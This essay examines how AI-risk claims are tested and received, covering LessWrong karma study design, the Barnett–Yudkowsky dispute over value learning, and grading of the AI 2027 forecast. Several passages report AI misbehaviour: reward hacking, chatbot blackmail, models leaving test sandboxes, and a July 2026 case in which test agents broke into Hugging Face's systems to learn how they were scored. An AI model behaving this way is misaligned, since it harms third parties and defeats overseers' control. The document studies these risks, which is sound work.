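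Topic and timing need similar treatment. *Talking to the crowd* (2015), a study of Reddit, compared sets of ten comments that people had posted one after another in the same discussion. A researcher could do the same with LessWrong comments. For posts, a regression can make all of these adjustments at once:

log(karma) = b × testable + c × confident + d × log(length) + author + topic + month

Here "testable" is 1 for a testable claim and 0 for an untestable one, "confident" is coded the same way, and each author, topic and month has its own adjustment. If b were −0.34, an untestable post would get about 40% more karma than an otherwise similar testable post. The month adjustment allows for growth in readership and changes to the voting system.

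Adjusting for the author can also remove part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure. If some authors became famous because their warnings could never be proven wrong, then their fame is one way untestable claims attract attention. Researchers should therefore run the regression with and without the author adjustment. Without it, the effect of untestability is harder to separate from the effect of talent, but a large gap between the two results would be a reason to study how the leading authors first became known.

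### How small a difference could it find?

Karma varies so much that chance could produce a fairly large difference between two groups. Researchers use logarithms to stop a few huge scores from dominating the average, though zero and negative scores have no logarithm and need separate treatment. If the standard deviation of the natural log of karma is 1.2 and a typical post gets 30 karma, about two-thirds of posts would fall between 9 and 100.

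By convention, a study is large enough if it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference it can detect that reliably, in log karma, is:

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ number of posts per group)

With 200 posts per group, this is 2.8 × 1.2 × 0.1, or 0.336. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of 1.40, so only a difference of about 40% would be detected reliably. Smaller differences need far more posts:

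| Posts per group | Smallest difference detected reliably |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96% |
| 200 | 40% |
| 680 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 10% |

Small differences matter if they compound. In the earlier example, a payoff only 17% higher was enough to make vague researchers the majority. If karma differed by 17%, a study with 200 posts per group would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it reliably would take about 950 posts per group. A result of "no significant difference" from the smaller study would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

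Finding the posts could also take a lot of work. If only one in five made a testable main claim, the coders would have to read about 1,000 posts to find 200 that did.

The standard deviation of 1.2 is an assumption, and the true value could be smaller. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern published the scores of 17 LessWrong posts by frequent authors, and their standard deviation in log karma is 0.72. At that value, 200 posts per group could reliably reveal a difference of about 22%. A random sample would include more beginners and probably vary more. Adjusting for author and topic would remove some of the variation. If the standard deviation is 1.2 and the adjustments removed 40% of the variance, the smallest difference that 200 posts per group could reliably reveal would fall from 40% to about 30%.

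### How it could give the wrong answer

Gwern collected those 17 scores to find out whether the first comment on a post influences the votes. After publishing each post, he or another participant tossed a coin, then used a second account to add a comment that began with either "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" and gave a stock reason. After a month, posts with the "Upvoted" comment averaged 44 karma and those with the "Downvoted" comment averaged 21. One very popular post accounted for much of the gap, and the result could easily be chance. But he also cites a much larger experiment on a news site, in which an early positive vote raised final ratings by 25% on average. So a few admirers who vote early could give a famous author's post an advantage unrelated to its claims.

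People also vote for conclusions they like. If most LessWrong readers expect catastrophe, and most untestable posts predict it, those posts will score well even if nobody cares about testability. The researcher should record which side each post favours and compare claims within each side. The evidence would be much more convincing if untestable claims also had an advantage among optimists' posts. Comments allow another check, because readers vote on agreement separately from karma.

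Novelty causes a similar problem. The first post to describe a danger may attract votes because the idea is new, an advantage the fifth annual update to a forecast lacks. If new ideas tend to start out vague, votes for originality will look like votes for vagueness. Coders could record whether each post introduces or revises an idea, and the researcher could compare posts of the same kind.

Deleted posts can reverse the result. Suppose 100 dated and 100 undated posts both average 40 karma, but 20 of the dated posts scored only 5 each and their writers delete them out of embarrassment. The remaining dated posts average 49, so dated claims now seem 22% more popular. *Talking to the crowd* had a similar problem because some comments disappeared before the researchers could download them. Saving every post on the day it appears and tracking it from then on would fix this, but it means waiting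 at least a year for an answer.

Coders may favour their own side even when they don't know who wrote a claim. A pessimist might read "AI will escape human control" as a clear prediction and "AI will stay under human control" as an empty assurance, and an optimist might do the opposite. Researchers could detect this bias by mixing in pairs of invented claims that differ only in direction, such as "By 2030 an AI will run on stolen servers for a month" and "No AI will run on stolen servers for a month before 2031". A coder who labels the two claims differently is probably judging the conclusion. It would also help to have a coder from each side label the same claims and a third person settle their disagreements.

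Honest coding mistakes also make real differences harder to detect. If 10% of the posts in each group belong in the other, the difference in log karma shrinks by a fifth, and a true advantage of 40% would look like 31%. The study would then need about 310 posts per group instead of 200 to detect it.

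## Checking what happens to claims when evidence arrives

Karma and links measure how far a claim spreads. To study its survival, a researcher has to go back to it after relevant evidence has come in and see what its author did next. That takes four steps:

1. Quote the claim as its author first made it, with the date.
2. Record what each side expected to see, using only what they wrote before the evidence arrived.
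3. Describe the evidence in terms that both sides would accept.
4. Classify the author's response.

Suppose someone wrote in 2024 that AI agents would be "useless for office work until 2030", and many offices were using them by 2026. The author could respond in four ways:

| Response | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Admits that the claim was wrong and stops making it | "I was wrong about agents." |
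| Open revision | Changes the claim and says so | "I was too pessimistic. I now think they will struggle only with jobs that take weeks." |
| Silent reinterpretation | Gives the old words a new meaning and presents it as the original one | "By 'useless' I always meant that they would need a supervisor." |
| No change | Repeats the claim or ignores the evidence | "Those offices are wasting their money." |

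People do sometimes withdraw their claims. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then building an intelligent machine to maximise that happiness. Such a machine might fill the world with smiling robots. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw, as Soares (2015) notes in *The Value Learning Problem*.

An author can also be right to change nothing, for instance if both sides expected the evidence. Silent reinterpretation is the response to worry about, because readers can't see that the evidence counted against the author's original claim. It includes both theory stretching and post-hoc precision. People can do it in good faith because they misremember what they once thought.

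It is also the hardest response to prove. An author will say "that isn't what I meant" whether critics misread the claim or the author has since changed its meaning. Before choosing this label, a coder should find something in the old text that conflicts with the new meaning, or a place where the author accepted the other meaning at the time. Otherwise, the coder should choose "unclear".

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

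Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, say that Yudkowsky and Soares predict nothing about earlier systems and fit old arguments to new evidence. They want a theory supported by evidence, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. The theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that training gives an AI preferences that nobody can predict from the training goal, much as natural selection gave humans a taste for ice cream. Because this theory is about training methods that companies already use, Barnett and colleagues think its consequences should be visible now. Yet millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

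Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's trained friendliness, but Barnett and colleagues answer that we could suspect anyone in the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Most readers will trust the cookies, and they would be right, because we know a lot about people who bring cookies to work and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no such experience of superintelligent machines. The two sides disagree about how many of the possible machines would be dangerous, so the comparison helps only someone who already thinks few would be.

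The accusation about old arguments needs quotations that set an early statement beside a later one, and the essay has none. Barnett and colleagues say it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their claims or had always been vague, since the theory is unfalsifiable either way. But the difference matters to a coder, because only someone who gives a claim a new meaning has changed it.

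### What defenders say

One defence is that the theory concerns only AI systems above some threshold of capability. S.K., who replied to the essay on LessWrong, points out that no known model could take over the world or even survive without human help. A model that tried would gain nothing, so both sides should expect good behaviour for now. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues added that some dangerous behaviours may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable.

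Gradual progress doesn't defeat this argument, because even if AI improved slowly, there would still be a first system able to kill everyone if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. But the argument needs a threshold that people could recognise, because otherwise no well-behaved AI could ever count as evidence against it.

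It also limits what the defenders can claim as support. If the six kinds of bad behaviour in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix count for the theory, good behaviour has to count against it, though perhaps by much less. Suppose that under the theory, each new model has a 10% chance of doing something like blackmail, and under a rival theory, 2%. A model that blackmails people then favours the theory by five to one, while a well-behaved model favours the rival by only 1.09 to one (0.98 divided by 0.90). So it can be consistent to treat blackmail as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. But 20 well-behaved models in a row would favour the rival by about 5.5 to one, enough to cancel one case of blackmail.

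Defenders also say that the essay misreads the evidence. Barnett and colleagues see human drives in it, but S.K. points out that Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after its developers reportedly told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Almost no ordinary person would react to that instruction that way. S.K. also mentions the chatbot GPT-4o's unexplained obsession with spirals, which two Claude models seem to share. Even if the drives are human, S.K. doesn't find this comforting, since humans have committed genocide.

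An EA Forum commenter went further and called the alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another replied that this might be a good argument, but it wasn't Yudkowsky and Soares's, which does depend on the preferences being alien. Anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should look for the strongest version of the case, but someone tracking what happened to a claim should stick to the original argument, because swapping in a better one would hide the original's failure.

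The same discussion includes a useful warning about giving credit for predictions. Some people credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with foreseeing how today's models would misbehave, including by reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted). But researchers had seen reward hacking before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, two researchers described a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Anyone who had read that paper could have predicted more reward hacking, so the prediction is weak evidence for the larger theory.

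Both sides could test at least one part of the theory now. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers don't get what they train for. Barnett and colleagues say they mostly do. They compare training an AI to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will predictably come to condemn it too. S.K. objects that people brought up to condemn extramarital sex have often had it anyway. Researchers could train a model towards some unusual value, put it in situations unlike its training, and count how often it acts on that value. If one side expected 95% and the other 60%, the result would probably count against at least one of them.

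### An older claim about human values

Two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett compared old statements with new evidence in a LessWrong post about how hard it would be to give an AI human values.

The best-known old text is Yudkowsky's 2007 story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user chose occurs. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and specify that she get further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because however many exceptions you add, you will have left out something you care about.

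GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, clearly understood that someone who wants their mother out of a burning building wants her out alive. Some people thought this refuted MIRI, because they believed MIRI had predicted that AI would never understand such things.

That was not Barnett's argument. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, put a notice at the top asking readers, above all, not to think he was saying it. He distinguished three tasks:

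| Task | What success would look like | What Barnett thought GPT-4 showed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding human values | The AI can work out what people want | It does, but MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would |
| Identifying them in a usable form | People can ask which outcomes are good and get sound answers | It does this nearly as well as an average person |
| Caring about them | The AI tries to bring those outcomes about | Nothing decisive |

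Barnett argued that MIRI had once treated the middle task as a hard problem in its own right, so its members should now be somewhat more optimistic. He had evidence from two talks. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky explained why alignment should be hard by telling a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong goal. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Soares also said that the critical work lay both in getting a system to learn the right values and in making it pursue them.

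MIRI replied that the hard part had always been making AI care. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky said that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had been writing about how to get something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictions. In May 2024 he added a note to the 2007 story that said much the same and pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

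Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of his at MIRI, explained why it should be harder to give an AI the right preferences than true beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, and training will correct those beliefs. An AI with the wrong preferences may still predict chemistry well. Suppose its developers want it to make diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that making diamonds will keep the developers happy. It will get the same rewards as an AI that wants diamonds. A commenter objected that developers can punish bad behaviour as often as they like during training, so training could correct bad preferences too.

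Bensinger also doubted that good answers to moral questions helped much. A programmer could always have told a machine to phone a random person and ask what was good, and nobody thought this solved alignment. One reply was that an AI with a language model inside it is more like someone phoning a person who is just as clever and already knows everything the caller is thinking. That is much better than phoning a random person, but it leaves open whether the AI will act on the advice.

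### Classifying the responses

In 2015, eight years before GPT-4, Soares wrote that it was not enough for a machine to understand human intentions, because its builders must also make it pursue them. The cruder charge against MIRI, that it invented this distinction to explain away the evidence from GPT-4, is therefore false.

Barnett's narrower charge is harder to dismiss. In the same report, Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task", and he spent most of it on problems in learning what people value. Bensinger and Yudkowsky leave out this difficulty when they say that the hard part was always making AI care. MIRI used to emphasise it, and language models have made visible progress on it.

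This progress doesn't solve the problem, however, and chatting with GPT-4 doesn't test Soares's main worry. A system that searches very hard for the highest-scoring outcome will tend to find strange ones that nobody thought to rule out, such as Hibbard's smiling robots. A language model might judge ordinary outcomes well and still give a horrible one its highest score. Researchers could check this by having a program search for the outcomes that a language model rates most highly and then asking people to judge them. If people approved, Barnett would have a much better case. If the top-rated outcomes were mostly bizarre, Soares's worry would have survived a fair test.

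A coder might record the dispute like this:

| Claim | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would understand human values | Yudkowsky and Bensinger repeat it | No change, and old texts support them |
| AI would not be this good with language so early | Bensinger says he and Yudkowsky had not predicted it, and that it changed some of their views | Open revision |
| Learning what people value is a hard problem in itself | Yudkowsky and Bensinger say the main difficulty was always elsewhere | Unclear: no change or silent reinterpretation |
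| GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic | A year later, Barnett stands by it but says he worded it carelessly | No change in substance, open revision of the wording |

Yudkowsky openly revised some of his views too. He said that the success of deep learning, the method behind current AI, made him much more pessimistic because nobody can see how the resulting systems work. He also said that the prominence of language models made him slightly more hopeful, because human sentences might come to play a central part in how an AI thinks. Barnett and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that language models never changed his mind. They could fairly complain that he hadn't said beforehand which developments would make him more hopeful and which would make him less so.

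Missing details made one old statement impossible to settle. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger was willing to call this a failed prediction, since AI understood English well before it could control much. Chris van Merwijk, who later helped write the paper on Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, thought it might still come true. The person Yudkowsky was praising had only said that control would follow understanding English within a few decades. Both readings are reasonable, because nobody had specified how much harder "modestly harder" meant.

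His co-author Vojta Kovarik did better. He agreed with MIRI that the problem was never about predicting human preferences, but he said he would change his mind if there were a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. People could observe this in an ordinary AI system, long before superintelligence.

Today's readers all know about chatbots, so asking them won't settle whether the 2007 story was about what AI would fail to understand. The comments people left at the time are better evidence. A researcher could have coders read them without seeing the later dispute and count how many commenters took the story to be about specifying goals, understanding them or caring about them. One LessWrong reviewer of Barnett's post suspected that memory was part of the problem. The reviewer admitted to having once thought that nobody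 could safely get even approximate human values out of a machine, and noted how easy it is in middle age to forget having changed one's mind.

### The same check on optimists

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, complained about unfalsifiable warnings two years before Barnett and colleagues did. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear that AI will kill everyone unscientific and asked what would refute it. He also argued that AI has no wants of its own, because it is code that people write and run, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will.

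If an AI harmed people in a way nobody had requested, Andreessen could still defend his claim by saying that the AI was only running code, which will be true of every AI whatever it does. His claim becomes testable if "wanting" means something people can observe, such as persistently pursuing a goal nobody assigned, but then he would have to accept some observations as evidence against it.

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AI would change the world too radically for anyone to foresee the results, and that extinction was just one remote possibility among many, so people should go ahead with it. His claim about unpredictability is testable, because it would be wrong if some forecasters turned out to have predicted the effects of AI well, years in advance. But the blogger Scott Alexander called this kind of reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", because someone who can't predict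 the results has no basis for calling extinction remote.

The optimists' most important claim is that trial and error will keep AI safe as it passes through intermediate levels of power. Barnett and colleagues compare an AI at that stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but can't take over the world. As worded, the claim is consistent with almost any bad news, since each new failure is a problem that people have now noticed.

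A coder could give the claim a date and a threshold. It would pass if, at the end of 2027, at least three quarters of the misbehaviour rates that the leading AI companies measured in 2026 had at least halved in their newest models. The rate at which Anthropic's Mythos models went outside a test sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1%, which would easily count as a success. Many pessimists would also expect such improvements, at least until AI becomes much more capable. If optimists gave the claim a 90% chance of passing and pessimists 70%, a pass would favour the optimists by only 1.3 to one, but a failure would favour the pessimists by three to one. Optimists who mean what they say about learning from mistakes should still want the test to be run.

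Barnett has also explained, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, how he thinks safety could extend to superintelligence. He argued that checking work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to spot bad actions by an AI slightly smarter than they are and train it accordingly. That AI could then help them align a smarter one, and so on, and he saw no obvious point at which the process must fail.

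A long series of steps can fail even if each step is fairly reliable. If each of ten steps worked 95% of the time and nobody noticed the failures, all ten would work only about 60% of the time. Barnett could reply that people would notice most failures and try again. Researchers can study this with today's models by hiding known bad actions in a strong model's work and counting how many a weaker model catches. If the share caught falls quickly as the gap in strength between the models widens, Barnett's steps will have to be very small.

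### Forecasting records and their limits

Deciding whom to believe would be easier if both sides had long records of public forecasts. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, LessWrong user Jotto999 (2022) compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a reputation as a forecaster, a person must publish forecasts beforehand, make them clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

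Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, for slowly reaching conclusions about AI that they could have reached years earlier. He hadn't published his own forecasts on the same questions. He also claimed that he had come out looking better than the economist Robin Hanson in their old debate about how suddenly AI would take off. Jotto999 called this an opinion formed afterwards, but praised Yudkowsky for making bets with two of his critics.

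Yudkowsky had said he didn't name dates because he thought naming them was bad for people's thinking and mental health, and because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions". He conceded that he behaved like someone whose middle estimate for advanced AI was well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that an untested intuition may be stupid too.

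A later reviewer of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* agreed with its argument but thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, since very few people in the community have a substantial forecasting record. Many optimists lack one too. Barnett, to his credit, offered in his 2023 post to bet anyone who doubted that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

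Even good records might not settle the main dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on Jotto999's post and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has pointed out that we can't use near-term events to tell which of two groups is right if both expect the same events. Suppose pessimists and optimists each give a 90% chance that by 2028 an AI agent will finish a month-long programming project without help. If one does, both groups will score well, and we will know no more about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

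Jotto999 had anticipated a version of this objection and thought it a poor excuse for not forecasting, because someone whose three-year forecasts are badly overconfident is unlikely to do better over thirty years. That seems right. If Yudkowsky's short-term forecasts turned out badly, we should trust his judgement less, but his theory might still be true. To test the theory, people have to look for events that the two sides predict differently.

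### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents took part. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

A pessimist can find a good deal of support here. The agents attacked another company, which OpenAI had not asked them to do, while pursuing a goal similar but not identical to the intended one. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say that developers don't get what they train for. The agents also acted together, in a test whose designers thought they had isolated them.

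An optimist can describe the same facts as an unusually large case of reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues named in 2025 as one of the more plausible future risks. The agents were apparently trying to get a better score, not to take over the world. People discovered the break-in, outsiders investigated it, and no one died. On this reading, engineers can learn from the mistake and improve the next test before the stakes get higher.

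Both readings are plausible, so there is reason to distrust anyone who says the incident proved them right. As a made-up example, if pessimists had given such a break-in a 30% chance of happening in 2026 and optimists 15%, it would have doubled the odds in the pessimists' favour. But Barnett and colleagues gave no probability for such an event in their essay, and Yudkowsky dislikes attaching numbers to dates. People on both sides may now sincerely remember having expected it. A coder who can't find an earlier forecast should write "no recorded expectation" and give neither side credit for a prediction.

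Both sides could still forecast what happens next, such as whether agents under test at a leading AI company will break into another organisation's systems again by the end of 2027. Suppose optimists, who trust in trial and error, say 20% and pessimists say 70%. A second break-in would favour the pessimists by 3.5 to one (0.70 divided by 0.20). If none happened by then, that would favour the optimists by about 2.7 to one (0.80 divided by 0.30).

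However, the company might prevent a repeat by making its tests harder to escape, without making the agents any less inclined to break out. Running newer models through a sealed copy of the July test and counting how many try to break out would be more informative. Optimists should expect the share to fall as developers correct the problem. A pessimist who thinks cleverer agents would recognise the test and not try should say so before anyone sees the result, and suggest a way to tell those agents from ones that are no longer inclined to break out.

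## What happened to people who published dated AI forecasts

If untestable claims do better because their authors never have to admit error, forecasters who name dates should suffer for it. The best-known case to check is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Its five authors complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and wrote that "sticking our necks out" would let people work out years later who had been right.

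Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already published a year-by-year AI forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but stopped at 2026. When he introduced *AI 2027* on the Alignment Forum, he said he had "chickened out", which suggests that precise forecasting feels risky even to people who are good at it.

Taking that risk turned out well for Kokotajlo. His 2021 post got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT it correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that companies would improve answers by letting models run longer, that America would restrict exports of AI chips, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date might take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following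 years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

### A story with numbers in it

The scenario follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 it sells AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 its researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster with AI than without it. In 2027 AI takes over the company's programming and then its research, and China steals a model. Each generation of AI builds a better one until OpenBrain has a superintelligence in December. Staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the other, the company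 slows down and narrowly succeeds in aligning its AI.

AI 2027 includes dozens of numbers in its story. It predicted that in 2026 OpenBrain would have $35 billion in revenue, China would have 12% of the world's AI computing power, and the best Chinese models would be six months behind. It also predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail is valuable even if each detail is improbable. For example, if a story contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

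The year in the title, 2027, caused the most trouble. It was Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI when the team began writing in 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying.

The most likely year and the median can be far apart, as in these invented figures:

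| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives in that year | 8% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year | 8% | 28% | 43% | 53% | 60% | |

The most likely year here is 2027, but the median is 2029. One reason for such a gap is that many different events could delay AI. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest would each do so, and each has a 30% chance of happening. The single most likely story includes none of them, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens.

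Some readers thought it disingenuous to put the most likely year in the title when every author's median was later. The authors had mentioned the difference at the time, but not very prominently. In November 2025 they added a note about it to the scenario's introduction.

### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism*. About 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Two mainstream Chinese news sites ran an article about the "doomsday timeline". Lifland told AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

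The scenario also reached politicians, though its effect on them is harder to determine. Vice President JD Vance engaged with it. When an interviewer asked him about pausing AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes this answer and concludes that the scenario completely failed to make him take a pause seriously. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

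A forecast full of dates can spread widely, but that doesn't show that the dates helped. The scenario was also a thriller about the end of the world, and Alexander, a popular writer, had redrafted it to make it more engaging. Lifland thinks the title contributed to people's interest in when AGI would arrive, but nobody published an undated version of the scenario for comparison.

### What critics found

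Readers who disagreed with the forecast could dispute particular numbers. It put the time from automated programming to superintelligence at about a hundred years for human researchers alone and about one year with AI. Steve Newman, a software engineer, replied that such a speed-up requires every part of the research to accelerate. If even 1% of the work can't go any faster, the research as a whole can speed up by at most 100 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that an AI better than the best people at every research task leaves no human bottleneck, and that a shortage of computing power was the more serious objection. They didn't settle the disagreement, but each knew exactly what the other was disputing.

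The most damaging criticism concerned the model the authors had used to estimate when AI would automate programming. The model extrapolates METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every six months, growth is exponential. Lifland put a 45% weight on growth being faster than that, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for all the doublings there could ever be is:

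6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The horizon then becomes infinite in five years, wherever it starts. Suppose a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of about four working years:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time at a steady six months per doubling | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 | 90 months | 48 months |
| 15 seconds | 21 | 126 months | 53 months |

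Because the model assumes each doubling takes less time than the last, making today's AI 60 times worse delays the result by only about half a year, much less than it should. Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit, complained that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if you started from "a sloth with an abacus". The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part of the model quickly and that nobody should apply it to arbitrary starting points.

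The blogger titotal then published a long critique of the model. He argued that the accelerating curve had no empirical support, and that a graph the authors had promoted on Twitter did not show what their model usually produced. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed about the graph, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their median much, then added that it plausibly would. In July 2025 his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

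Another reader suspected that the authors had chosen the model's settings to match their intuitions. Lifland conceded that he had probably done this to some extent, and that the model's many adjustable settings were a reason to distrust its forecasts. Louis and Dubova found the same weakness in flexible theories, which can fit old data too easily. But critics could find this weakness in the forecasting model only because the authors had published it.

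Critics also published predictions. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 that several companies would compete closely, with no single leader, and that China would not suddenly "wake up" to AI. Both objections look right so far. He also doubted that China would clearly fall behind, and in August 2026 the best Chinese models were still about seven months behind.

### How the grade of 65% came about

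In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario reached a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication. By a simple calculation, that is a third of the predicted pace.

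| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were roughly on schedule. The authors thought that AI's abilities mattered more, so they averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories.

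To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the seven computing predictions averaged 95% and the other eight averaged 58%. The average of all 15 is then 75%. But if computing is only one of five categories, and the other four also average 58%, the average across categories is (95 + 4 × 58) ÷ 5, or 65%. The median is high for a similar reason. With nearly half of the predictions clustered around 95%, the middle one will be close to that cluster.

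All three figures are fair summaries of the same results. Choosing an average after seeing the results would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the authors chose one of the least flattering. Agreeing on the averaging rule in April 2025 would have been better still.

One prediction got two different grades because the original graph contained a mistake. METR's measure of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was moving at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace in the original graph. People could therefore call the forecast a success or a failure depending on which figure they used.

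The verbal predictions were harder to score. The authors had written that companies would update their models "frequently", and counted this as correct. A reader replied that they had never said how often that was, and that he had imagined daily or weekly retraining. They were more careful in predicting that 2025 would bring no chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, adding a footnote that limited this to behaviour users hadn't encouraged. They listed Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a potential counterexample, but even with the footnote they couldn't decide how far it counted, because users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour.

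### A verdict that kept changing

Someone who looked up the forecast once, and never again, could have come away with almost any opinion of it:

| Date | What the authors published | How the scenario looked |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median dates for AGI of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | Bold |
| January 2026 | Median dates for AGI of December 2030 and January 2035 | Much too fast |
| February 2026 | Progress at 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast, but recognisable |
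| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Less far off |
| August 2026 | Progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace | A little fast |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario | Too slow, on that measure |

The AI Futures Project reported the April change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It concerns an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave the 70–90% range in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

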